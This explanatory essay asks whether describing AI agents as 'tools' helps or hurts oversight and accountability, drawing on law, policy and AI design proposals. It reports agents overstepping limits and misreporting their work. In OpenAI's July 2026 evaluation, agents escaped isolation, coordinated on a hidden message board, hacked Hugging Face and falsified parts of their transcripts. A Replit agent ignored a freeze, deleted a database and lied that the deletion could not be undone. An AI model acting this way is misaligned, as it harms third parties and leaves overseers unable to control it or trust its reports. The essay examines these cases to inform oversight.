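# Does calling AI a mere tool weaken or strengthen oversight of AI agents?

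## What "tool", "agent" and "oversight" mean in this dispute

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts on other systems without a person approving each step. Companies use agents to write software, schedule meetings, order goods and manage workflows, and some agents now pass parts of their work to other agents. Many officials, lawmakers and scholars, including the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, hold that an AI system is only a tool, so the people and companies behind it remain answerable for any damage it does. Others think this description no longer fits once a system works for hours or days without direction, and that it leaves nobody at fault for some harms.

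*Tool framing* is the claim that an AI system is an instrument of people, and that responsibility for what it does therefore always lies with people or companies. Whether the second part follows from the first depends on what "tool" means, and people use the word in at least four senses.

### Four claims in one word

Someone who calls an AI system a tool can mean four different things. The descriptive claim is that the system has no goals or will of its own. The legal claim is that it is an object people can own, not a legal person that could own property or be sued. The claim about blame is that people answer for everything the system does. The design demand is that engineers should build AI to act only under human direction. Anyone who makes this demand concedes that a system could act without human direction, which is an odd thing to say of a system with no goals or will of its own.

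Five familiar cases show how easily the four come apart.

| | No goals or will of its own? | An object in law? | Do people answer for everything it does? | Does it act only under direction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | Yes | Yes | Yes, freak accidents aside | Yes |
| Thermostat | Yes, unless a set temperature counts as a goal | Yes | Yes, freak accidents aside | No: it turns on the heating while the household sleeps |
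| Chatbot | Disputed | Yes | Mostly accepted | Mostly: it replies when someone writes |
| Coding agent | Disputed | Yes | Disputed | No: it chooses most of its own steps |
| Guard dog | No | Yes | The owner answers for much of it | No: the owner wants it to act alone at night |

A guard dog is a difficult case for anyone who treats the four claims as one, because it plainly has a will of its own and its owner can still be answerable for what it does. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, describes a project at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center in which Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain want to sort AI systems as medieval English law sorted animals, by how dangerous they are and by whether some person or organisation can answer for them. Weinstock calls the working dogs of that period "a tool for hunting, protection, and killing" and adds that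 they were very dangerous. He evidently sees no contradiction in calling an animal with its own will a tool.

So people can be to blame even when the descriptive claim is false. A thing can also lack a will without anyone being to blame for what it does. If the head flies off a hammer because of a flaw that no inspection could have found, perhaps nobody was careless, though the law may still make the manufacturer pay. Whether a thing has a will and whether a person is to blame for it are separate questions, and an argument from one to the other needs a further step.

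A thermostat acts without approval, and nobody finds this troubling. Its owner can foresee both of its possible actions, turning the heating on and turning it off. A coding agent also acts without approval, but no one can list beforehand what it might do. This wide range of possible actions strains the claim about blame more than the absence of a person at the controls does.

A chatbot falls between a simple tool and an agent. New York City's MyCity, a chatbot for business owners, told some of them that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. The Harvard group compares such a system to a Pomeranian, because it is low in risk and has a clear owner, and holds the city responsible for correcting the errors and compensating anyone they hurt. The claim about blame still holds here, even though nobody at City Hall wrote the harmful answer.

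The legal claim is true of all five, so it doesn't distinguish between them. It is also the only one of the four claims that a legislature could make false by passing a law.

### AI agents, legal agents and the people around them

Lawyers used the word "agent" long before computer scientists did. In law, an agent is someone who has agreed to act for another person, the principal, and under that person's control, as an estate agent does when selling a house for its owner. The term "AI agent" describes how a system works and implies nothing about its legal status.

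An AI agent differs from a chatbot partly in the software around its language model. According to Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from a European think tank, agents typically have "scaffolding", software that connects the model to browsers, databases and other programs so that its output can trigger actions. Being an agent is also a matter of degree. A system is more of an agent the more it can work from vague goals, take consequential actions and adapt to changing circumstances.

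There is no agreed definition beyond this. Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, reviewed 21 peer-reviewed articles on governing such systems and found two main approaches. Some writers treat the AI as both a system that pursues goals autonomously and a tool for planning and carrying out tasks. Others treat it as the agent of a particular principal. The first approach combines autonomy with being a tool, though much of the public argument treats the two as opposites. Singapore's government published a framework for agentic AI in January 2026 with a working definition based on independent planning over multiple steps, but acknowledged that experts have reached no consensus.

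An AI agent is not a legal agent under the ordinary legal definition, because it has agreed to nothing. The shared word can lead people to infer wrongly that the company using the system is bound by its acts, as any principal would be, or that the system acted and the company did not. The technical definition of "agent" supports neither conclusion. Courts might still choose to apply rules from the law of agency to AI agents, but they would need reasons other than the name.

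The developer builds the system, the deployer puts it to work and gives it access to other systems, and the user gives it a task. Suppose a software firm builds a coding agent, a bank installs it with access to customer records, and a clerk asks it to clear out old entries, but the agent deletes live accounts. The firm never saw the bank's records, the bank never saw how the firm trained the model, and the clerk typed one sentence. Interface, which sorts everyone into developers and users, proposes five levels of autonomy for such cases. At the two lowest, liability stays largely with the user, and it moves towards the developer as the user's control shrinks.

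The best-known measure of how long agents can work alone is based on how long the same tasks would take a person. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes a "time horizon" for each model, which Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, defines as the human completion time of software tasks that the AI solves with 50% probability. A model with a forty-hour horizon therefore succeeds half the time on work that would take a person forty hours, though the model itself may need far less time, or more. METR updated its measurements in November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, repeats figures from the news outlet The Information showing that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and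 that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

The gains, however, are largest where a computer can check the result. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Work inside companies is also messier than a benchmark. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart with those OpenAI and Google measured on their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

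In a dispute about oversight, how long an agent runs matters more than how difficult its task is, and reliability is only part of the concern. An agent that fails at its task can keep running and trying things for days, as happened in July 2026.

### The Hugging Face incident

That month OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was measuring how well several of its models could attack software. In each of the 898 tasks in the test, ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a given weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI reduced the agents' safeguards to measure their full ability. It meant to keep them isolated from the internet and from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and some of those may have no solution.

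Agents stuck on such tasks found a way to leave messages for each other in a shared internal service. They got onto the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and took credentials and a limited amount of private data. OpenAI says a primary reason was that the agents were trying to look up solutions online. But according to an outside investigation, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents could already produce the answers. They seem to have been looking for clues about how the automated marking worked, because they expected it to disqualify answers obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test contained no such check, so the break-in could not have improved any score.

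On 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, that roughly 1,200 of them joined the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face (Liu 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The last three numbers match METR's August report, which two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, wrote from data that OpenAI supplied. The first does not quite match, because the August report has "tens of thousands" of agents at launch. The share of agents that joined the board was therefore about one in eight by Painter's figure and smaller by the report's.

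Neither OpenAI's public summary nor the technical report it released the same day gives a count of agents. Hugging Face counted the attackers' actions instead, and recovered about 17,600 of them from 9 to 13 July, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*.

The legal claim still holds after the incident, because the agents were OpenAI's property. The design demand failed, because OpenAI itself writes of "dangerous actions that no human directed". The descriptive claim is harder to defend, since some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and information for the group, while others read the same messages and declined to join, one of them calling the activity "clearly unethical". A defender of the descriptive claim can answer that OpenAI's training had rewarded elaborate cheating and improvised communication, and that the agents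 were repeating what had been rewarded. That is probably where the behaviour came from, but a guard dog's aggression also comes from breeding and training, and few people would conclude that the dog has no will.

OpenAI developed, deployed and used the agents itself, so it is unusually simple to identify who was behind them. Farrar nonetheless presents the incident as one version of the Harvard group's most alarming category, "wolves", meaning dangerous systems for which nobody identifiable can answer. That label seems wrong for the July incident, because the agents had an owner that came forward. It would fit better if the same agents had been running on rented computers under a false name.

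### Seeing, stopping and holding answerable

Oversight means that people can see what an agent does, can stop or correct it, and can hold someone answerable afterwards. The claim about blame mainly concerns holding someone answerable, and a company can accept full blame for an agent without monitoring it. The design demand concerns seeing what the agent does and stopping it.

OpenAI had trouble seeing what its models were doing because information did not reach the people who needed it. An internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the evaluation and its improvised message board. When a larger failure followed on 4 July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not realise that the board existed or understand what it meant. OpenAI also had automated monitors that checked the models' written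 reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run them on these evaluations. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's own systems raised the decisive alarm on 19 July, and connecting the two took another day.

OpenAI could have stopped the agents much earlier, but it had no rule about when to do so. On 27 June the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. After the failure in early July, the company took the affected service offline, repaired it, and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. It began shutting them down on 19 July, six days after the intrusion had ended, and halted all use of the main model on 25 July. OpenAI has since adopted a rule that, for the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within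 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

Holding someone answerable requires knowing who is responsible and having a usable record of what happened. OpenAI identified itself on 21 July, but a usable record has been harder to get. METR's investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to rely for much of the reading on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says that no tampering it observed reached the logs its graders and monitors use. OpenAI also chose which dates the investigators could examine and could redact non-public information from their report, though METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. On 29 September, a legal advocacy group sued OpenAI over the incident in a California court,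 seeking an injunction but no damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", and it is still unsettled how laws that depend on human intent apply when no human intended the break-in.

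## The argument that the word "tool" keeps people answerable

People who insist on the word "tool" are mostly worried about excuses. A company whose agent has done damage could reply that the agent did it, and a court or the public might accept that. The argument for refusing this reply has four steps:

1. Only people and companies can suffer punishment, pay compensation or change their conduct because of either.
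2. Describing software as an actor invites the people behind it to shift blame onto it.
3. Blame that lands on software achieves nothing, because nobody pays and nobody has a reason to be more careful next time.
4. Law and public speech should therefore refuse to describe software as an actor.

As with the guard dog, none of this depends on whether an AI system has a will of its own.

Describing an AI agent as an actor does not necessarily shift blame away from the company behind it. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing to take any long report on the Hugging Face incident and replace "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". He said the result would "read like a criminal indictment", as Johnson reported in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026). An employee is also an actor, yet the substitution makes OpenAI look more responsible. Describing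 software as an actor helps a company only if people also see that actor as independent of the company.

### Bryson's version

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson gave the argument its best-known form in a 2010 book chapter, *Robots Should Be Slaves*. By "slave" she meant a servant that somebody owns, and she later regretted the word because of its human history. She reasoned that people own robots and determine their goals and behaviour, either directly or by deciding how the robots acquire their intelligence. If people treat robots as persons anyway, she argued, they will assign responsibility to the wrong party and give machines the care and money they owe to one another.

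Today the argument depends largely on the words about acquiring intelligence, because nobody writes out a language model's behaviour line by line. The developer chooses the training, and the behaviour follows from it in ways the developer only partly predicts. Bryson's reasoning gives good grounds for holding the developer answerable for that choice, but it is less clear that choosing the training determines everything the system later does.

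Bryson also wanted engineers to build robots as things people own, and to avoid building any to which people would have moral obligations. On this view, a robot's makers have to secure its status as a tool. In the same year, a group of British researchers that included Bryson drafted a set of principles for robotics that contained a similar idea. One principle reads "Humans, not robots, are responsible agents." The group evidently saw that this doesn't identify anyone in particular, since another principle adds that it should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any given robot.

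In 2017 Bryson and two legal scholars, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, wrote about legal personhood, the capacity to hold rights and duties in one's own name. The European Parliament had just asked the European Commission to consider creating a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. *Of, for, and by the people* accepts that a legislature could create such a status, since companies are legal persons too. It opposes doing so because a robot with no money and nothing to lose would give its victims no real remedy, and because people could use the robot as a shield, keeping the profits while it took on the liability.

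This argument is stronger than the one about public speech. A law that made an agent the only defendant would move liability away from its owner, while a press release saying an agent had "gone rogue" would do so only if it persuaded a court or regulator.

### Ferguson in Austin

Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition. At a Reuters event in Austin, Texas, on 25 September 2026, he was asked about an OpenAI agent that had hacked an Australian government health website. Bolt's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI* (2026) quotes his answer at the greatest length. Ferguson said that as long as he was chairman he would resist "this anthropomorphizing of these tools", including the idea that they "have wills and desires of their own". He said AI companies had announced that agents broke loose,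 but in many cases the audit trails, or logs of what a system was told and did, showed that "they were instructed to go do things and they did it". He mentioned an online joke in which a man tells his computer to hack a website and is horrified when it does. Ferguson said "the man who wielded the hammer" ought to suffer the consequences.

Ferguson claimed that the systems have no will, that they did as they were told, and that the person using them should answer for what they did. The argument for calling AI a tool depends only on the third claim. Because he also made the first two, his position depends on facts that someone can check.

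According to Zweifel-Keegan's October 2026 column *A view from DC*, published by an association of privacy professionals, Ferguson wants to use existing product liability and consumer protection laws and did not ask for new ones. Zweifel-Keegan expects Ferguson's emphasis on audit trails to work as an unofficial federal standard. Companies would need unalterable logs showing who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied. Such logs would improve oversight even if Ferguson is wrong about what they will show.

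Brinsa points out in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (2026) that the remarks have no legal force because no rule, statute or court decision backs them. Later, on 14 October, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas for documents about recent safety and security incidents, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy* (2026).

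### How the same word cleared a developer

Exactly two years before the Austin event, Ferguson had used the comparison with tools to defend an AI company, Rytr. It sold a writing service with more than 40 functions, one of which drafted customer reviews. Subscribers paying $29 a month could generate unlimited reviews. The FTC, then under different leadership, accused Rytr of giving its customers the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive consumers. Courts developed this theory a century ago in a case about a clothing maker that supplied shops with falsely labelled goods.

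*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) objected that the same theory would condemn the makers of pencils, printers and typewriters, since any of these can help someone to lie. Ferguson wrote that almost every technology "since the first time a human being sharpened a stick" has some illegal use. He argued that the supplier of a product with both lawful and unlawful uses should be liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to break the law. He found no sign of that in the case, because the complaint did not identify a single published review that Rytr had generated.

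The FTC adopted Ferguson's view in December 2025, when it set aside the settlement that had banned Rytr from offering the review function, as Bloomberg Law reported in *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025). The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* repeats the pencils passage. The most awkward fact in the complaint was that some users had generated hundreds or even thousands of reviews. The commissioners answered that the complaint never alleged that Rytr knew these reviews were deceiving anyone, or even that the reviews had appeared in public. The Consumer Federation of America, in *CFA Statement on the FTC's Corporate Pardon of Rytr*, accused the agency of putting "tech company profits over people".

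The dissent and the Austin remarks are consistent if responsibility goes to whoever uses the tool. Rytr's customers would have posted the false reviews, so they were the users. In July 2026 OpenAI was running its own agents, so it was the user. Ferguson also backed a case, announced on the same day as Rytr's, against DoNotPay, which the FTC accused of deceiving consumers about what its own AI could do. But holding the user responsible strongly favours developers, because most of their agents work for somebody else.

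The dissent also doesn't help with the hardest cases. Ferguson wanted a knowledge requirement so that suppliers would not be held responsible for "the subsequent acts of independent third parties", such as a dishonest shopkeeper with a subscription. But when an agent breaks into a company that nobody asked it to attack, there may be no dishonest customer. The relevant knowledge is then what the developer knew about its own product, which the comparison to pencils doesn't address.

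### What courts and legislatures have done

In 2022 Jake Moffatt needed to fly to a grandmother's funeral. According to Air Canada's chatbot, a passenger could book at full fare and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada refused to pay because its policy required passengers to apply before the flight. The case went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims and does not set binding precedent.

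In the tribunal's February 2024 decision, tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that Air Canada, by denying liability for its chatbot's information, was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". News reports attributed this phrase, which made the case famous, to the airline rather than to Rivers. He rejected the suggestion. He wrote that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and that it "makes no difference whether the information comes from a static page or a chatbot", a passage that the California Senate Rules Committee's analysis *AB 316* (2025) reproduces. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

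California's legislators had the case in mind when they wrote AB 316, the first of these measures aimed directly at the autonomy defence, in which a defendant denies liability because the AI acted by itself. The law, now section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, applies when someone sues a person or company that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system over harm it allegedly caused. The defendant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) records that the bill passed its final Assembly vote 78 to 0 and became law on 13 October 2025. The section took effect on 1 January 2026.

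Ferguson denies that agents break loose, but the California statute defines AI as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy". A defendant may therefore be right that its system acted autonomously, but this will not help its defense. California holds people responsible without denying that agents break loose, which seems wiser, because the rule will still work if Ferguson's denial turns out to be false. The word "tool" does not appear in the section, but the Senate Rules Committee used it when explaining that people must answer for harm they do "regardless of the sophistication or autonomy of the tools they use".

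The practical effect so far is probably small. The committee's staff knew of no defendant who had succeeded with the autonomy defence, and cited only Air Canada as having tried it. The California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) describes the bill as "largely preemptive" and lists the arguments that companies sued over AI had made instead, all of which remain available. Some invoked the constitutional protection of free speech, some the federal law that shields websites from liability for their users' posts, and others argued that the plaintiff had not proved every element of the claim. The Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego, which co-sponsored the bill, still saw a reason to act early, because courts had taken 25 years to hold Amazon's marketplace to the same product liability rules as a corner shop.

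Other states have legislated on AI personhood. Idaho enacted a law in 2022 under which artificial intelligence "shall not be granted personhood", and in 2024 Utah forbade government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI. In Kentucky, Representative Adrielle Camuel announced a bill in September 2026, not yet enacted, that would confirm that AI is not a person and cannot shield anyone from criminal liability, according to James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026).

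These laws secure the legal claim that an AI system is an object and not a legal person. They would block the kind of scheme that worried Bryson and her co-authors, in which a company shifts its liability to a robot. But they do not make anyone answerable for what the system does. Utah's list of things that cannot be persons also includes plants, bodies of water and the weather, and listing them does not make anyone liable for the damage they cause. Camuel's second clause, on criminal liability, is closer to California's approach because it deals with the excuse directly.

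### Did the systems do as they were told?

Ferguson's account of the audit trails is hard to reconcile with what happened in July. Johnson writes that no human at OpenAI, Anthropic or any other leading AI company "directed, asked or even suggested" that agents hack their victims. OpenAI says that no person ordered the attack on Hugging Face, and METR concluded the same after investigating. Ferguson said only that his description fitted "a lot of" the incidents, and he did not list which ones.

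In a looser sense, he was right even about Hugging Face. OpenAI had told its agents to hack, since the test measured hacking. But in the joke that Ferguson repeated, the man gets exactly the hack he asked for, whereas OpenAI told its agents to attack the test programs and they attacked a real company.

Sometimes an agent does the opposite of what it was told. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) describes a 12-day trial in 2025 of a coding agent from the company Replit. The user, Jason Lemkin, had told the agent not to touch live data and had declared a freeze on code changes. On the ninth day, the agent wiped a database with records of more than 1,200 executives. It had also invented over 4,000 user records. It then falsely told Lemkin that the deletion could not be reversed, but he recovered the data himself. A complete audit trail would show that Lemkin gave the agent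 an instruction and the agent ignored it. That trail has to come from logs made at the time, because an agent's own account can be unreliable, as it was here.

A defender of tool framing can fall back on a broader sense of "told", as Medsker and Virmani do. They argue that the apparent decision to delete a database always results from permissions someone defined, training someone designed and a deployment someone authorised. Explaining a failure by "autonomous behavior" stops the inquiry just before it reaches those people, which is a fair criticism of many incident reports. Bolt similarly describes the Hugging Face incident as more a failure of the people who should have been monitoring the agents than a machine acting on its own.

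The broader sense supports a weaker conclusion. Someone who orders a break-in is responsible for it in almost any circumstances, but someone who merely made it possible may not be. If a locksmith teaches an evening class that makes some burglaries possible, we would want to know whether he had reason to suspect his pupils before blaming him. So the claim that people answer for what agents do can still hold without Ferguson's factual premise, but it then depends on those people having been careless, which someone must prove in each case.

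Treating instructions as the test is also risky, because it would catch a company whose logs show a precise harmful order to an agent but could miss one that set a vague goal, granted wide access and stopped watching. The second company's conduct might be more dangerous, but its logs would contain no harmful order.

### Whose tool is it?

Even if everyone agrees that an agent is a tool, the argument so far doesn't establish who must answer for it. The person holding a hammer controls what it does, but the developer, the deployer and the user each control a different part of what an agent does.

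Brinsa describes a case from April 2026 involving at least four companies. PocketOS, a small maker of car rental software, was using a coding agent from Cursor that ran on an Anthropic model. While working in a test environment, the agent had a problem with its credentials. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held both the live database and the backups. The deletion took about nine seconds. PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, but had also left a token that could delete live data where the agent could find it. The cloud provider carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation. Anthropic trained the model that broke the rules, and Cursor built the product around it. Each of the four could sincerely call the agent a tool and say that one of the others was responsible.

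The same ambiguity arises inside a single company. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was assigned to fix a defect in a service that lets cloud customers track their costs. It deleted the live environment to rebuild it, and the service was down for 13 hours for customers in mainland China. According to Medsker and Virmani, Amazon attributed this to "user error" because an engineer had broader permissions than they should have had. They object that no engineer could have stepped in once the agent began, and that Amazon's rule requiring two people to approve such changes had never covered changes made by an agent. Calling the outage "user error" treats the agent as a tool and keeps a human answerable, as supporters of the word "tool" expect, but it may be the wrong person.

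Writers who agree that the machine cannot be responsible still disagree about who is. Ferguson's comparison to a hammer makes the user responsible. Medsker and Virmani place the responsibility "closest to the harm" on developers, because developers set the training objectives and initial permissions. The two writers give deployers the duty to limit access and to build in a real power to stop the agent. The think tank Interface would move liability from user to developer as the system's autonomy grows. The California statute stops defendants from blaming the machine. It covers those who developed, modified or used the AI, leaves the courts to choose between them, and expressly lets each defendant present evidence of the "comparative fault of any other person or entity".

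### Losing an excuse and being liable

The technology industry opposed AB 316, arguing that it would make companies pay for any harm connected with AI. TechNet, a lobby group of technology executives, warned of strict liability, which requires no proof of intent or carelessness. In a joint letter with the California Chamber of Commerce, it also feared that judges would read the ban as excluding all evidence about how an AI system behaved. The Senate amended the bill on 2 September 2025 to clarify that defendants keep every other defence, including evidence about causation and foreseeability. The law firm Baker Botts concludes that the statute "does not create strict liability" and removes only one argument.

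An imaginary case in the California Assembly's analysis shows how much a plaintiff still has to prove. A company that sells navigation software for self-driving cars skips recommended safety checks to save money and never properly tests how the software handles construction zones. A car using the software meets an unmarked road closure, speeds up instead of stopping, and badly injures a pedestrian. To win a negligence claim, the pedestrian must show that the company owed a duty of care, that skipping the tests breached it, that the breach foreseeably caused the injury, and that the pedestrian was harmed. The company can still argue that the carmaker should have fitted a manual override, which would reduce its share of the damages, but it can't argue that the software's decision to accelerate was an independent cause that breaks the link between the company and the injury.

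If the company had run every recommended test, but the closure was unlike anything in them, the pedestrian might be unable to show a breach. The claim would then fail without the company having to mention autonomy, unless the software counted as a defective product, for which liability can arise without carelessness.

A company barred from pleading that its AI agent acted by itself could still make a similar defence by arguing that nobody could have predicted what the agent did. According to the Assembly's analysis, the bill was meant to prevent defendants from arguing that an AI acted unforeseeably. Yet the final text still allows evidence about foreseeability, and courts will go by the text. An agent that chooses its own steps is hard to predict largely because it acts by itself, so a good lawyer could use much the same evidence to argue that its actions were unforeseeable. How far judges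 will allow this is unsettled.

Even Moffatt needed more than the failure of Air Canada's excuse to win. Rivers also found negligent misrepresentation, because the airline owed its customer a duty of care, had not taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate, and had caused a loss to someone who reasonably relied on it. All of that was easy to show. As Medsker and Virmani observe, the case had one identifiable victim, one distinct loss, one simple chain of causes and a tribunal able to hear it, and cases of harm by agents will rarely have all four.

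Rytr's case also shows the gap, though here the company was cleared. The FTC cleared it on the ground that it had sold a tool with honest uses and had no known reason to expect its customers to break the law, not because it blamed its software.

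## Keeping AI a tool by limiting what it may do alone

People who use "tool" as a design requirement want AI systems built so that they can do little without a person. Unlike rules about who must answer for an agent, this approach changes the agent itself. Its supporters disagree about whether to remove a system's goals, remove its power to act, narrow the range of things it can do, or limit how long it runs. Each option has different drawbacks.

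### Karnofsky's tool and Gwern's reply

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was deciding whether to recommend the Singularity Institute, a research charity that hoped to make superhuman AI safe by giving it the right goals. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he objected that the charity had neglected a safer kind of system, which he called tool AI.

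In Karnofsky's description, tools and agents both start by calculating which action A would maximise some quantity P, given a fixed set of data D. A tool then shows the user the calculation, including A, its likely effects and the alternatives, while an agent executes A. Google Maps is a tool in this sense because it scores possible routes and displays the best one but doesn't drive the car. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect such a system to trick anyone, since it isn't trying to bring anything about.

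Karnofsky's tool could be as intelligent and general as its makers liked, provided it lacked the execution step. Compliance looks easy to check, because an inspector can read the program to see whether it contains instructions to execute anything. The check is still easy with today's language models, but it gives less assurance. A coding agent without its scaffolding can only produce text, so it is a tool in Karnofsky's sense, but a competent programmer can soon put the scaffolding back.

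The best-known reply is by the writer Gwern Branwen. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that agents will outcompete tools because they are more useful and because acting makes them more intelligent. A system that can act can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a question and which experiment to run next. Gwern also offers a short proof that agents are at least as capable as tools, because an agent can always decline to act and so can do whatever a tool does. The proof assumes that the agent learns when not to act, and it covers only performance, so an agent that matches every tool could still be much more dangerous.

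The history of language models partly supports both positions. The models gained much of their knowledge by predicting a fixed body of text, which requires no action in the world. But developers now also train them by trial and error on tasks, as Gwern would have expected.

### What the current proposals would forbid

The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, sees the greatest danger in systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, is expert but narrow. Aguirre wants to keep society from building systems that are strong in all three.

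His detailed rules are looser than that, banning outright only systems that exceed 10²⁷ operations in training or 10²⁰ operations per second in use, until an international agreement lifts the cap. Below the cap, a developer could still build a system strong in all three properties if a government approved its safety plan before training. Before release, the developer would also need a safety case (a documented argument that the risk of major harm stays below a set level) and an off-switch that nobody can remove.

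Inspectors could use the chips to check compliance with the cap. Few companies make these chips, and they could be designed to stop working without regular permission from a regulator. But a fixed cap on computation weakens as methods improve. Aguirre cites a finding that the computation needed for a given level of image recognition has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, after three years the same cap would allow results that originally required about sixteen times as much computation.

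Autonomy is harder to check. Aguirre would exempt a "passive" system from his strictest liability rules, but only if it is "very limited in its ability even under modest modification" to act without human involvement. Few leading models of 2026 would qualify, because most act well once someone adds scaffolding, which is a modest modification. Agents that can finish a working week's worth of software tasks probably already meet his definitions of all three properties. If so, his rules would require withdrawing products that people rely on, and he warns that rolling back a deployed system is extremely difficult. He also admits, in the chapter *Engineering the future*, that cures for diseases would take longer without such systems, which he calls "a real cost".

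Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, proposes building AI without goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that dangerous agency requires goals, the ability to affect the world, and intelligence. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would be intelligent but have no goals, and its only action would be to report probabilities. If asked whether a drug will lower blood pressure, it would give a probability and an explanation without trying to get anyone to take the drug.

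Bengio's proposal addresses a weakness in Karnofsky's. A system that only answers questions can still learn to steer people, because developers train chatbots partly on human ratings, and raters often like flattery. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) therefore restricts the training. The proposed system learns a function Q(y | x) that approximates P(y | x, D), the probability that statement y is true in context x given a fixed dataset D. Training may reward closeness to that probability, but not anything that happens because somebody used the answer. Most sentences in the data would be presented as things someone said, so that the system learns to explain human wishes without adopting them.

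The design still allows agents. Separate software could propose actions, and the predictor would compare the chance of harm if the system acted with the chance if it abstained. It would measure the difference in log-odds, which are log(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p, and block the action if the difference exceeded a threshold. If abstaining carries a 1% chance of harm and acting 2%, the difference is about 0.7 in natural logarithms. A user could also turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and carrying out the answers. The 2025 paper acknowledges this and says technical safeguards would need the support of law.

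An auditor would have to examine how the developer trained the system, because its answers alone don't show what the training rewarded. The 2026 paper proves that, under stated assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. The proof doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse, and the paper sets requirements for preparing the data but doesn't give a finished algorithm. The main drawback is that the system can't learn from the results of its own actions, which Gwern considers essential to intelligence. Bengio and his co-authors reply that good predictions can also guide the choice of experiments. Nobody can measure how much this drawback limits the system until someone builds it in full.

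The narrowest of the current proposals came from four researchers at Hugging Face. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) oppose only systems that can write and run their own code beyond constraints set in advance. They accept agents that choose their own steps from functions a developer has supplied. An inspector could list those functions and test whether the agent can run anything else.

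However, a coding agent's job is to write and run new code, so whether it complies depends on the barriers around it. OpenAI meant to isolate its test agents, but they got out. A system designed to follow this rule can therefore still break it. The four researchers found "no clear benefit" in full autonomy. If so, we would lose almost nothing by banning it, but their own analysis says that assistance and efficiency can increase as a system gains autonomy.

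None of these proposals limits how long an agent may run, though the 2025 Scientist AI paper suggests restricting how far ahead an agent can plan. A time limit would be the easiest rule to check. It might also have helped in July, when agents stuck on their tasks kept trying things for days. But it would rule out the long jobs that many customers want agents to do.

### The economic objection

Restricting the design of AI systems achieves little if everyone buys unrestricted ones. Bengio himself told Fortune (2026) that the pressure to automate work and cut costs is "irresistible". *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that AI companies are trying to make their systems agentic because users want agentic systems and building them makes business sense.

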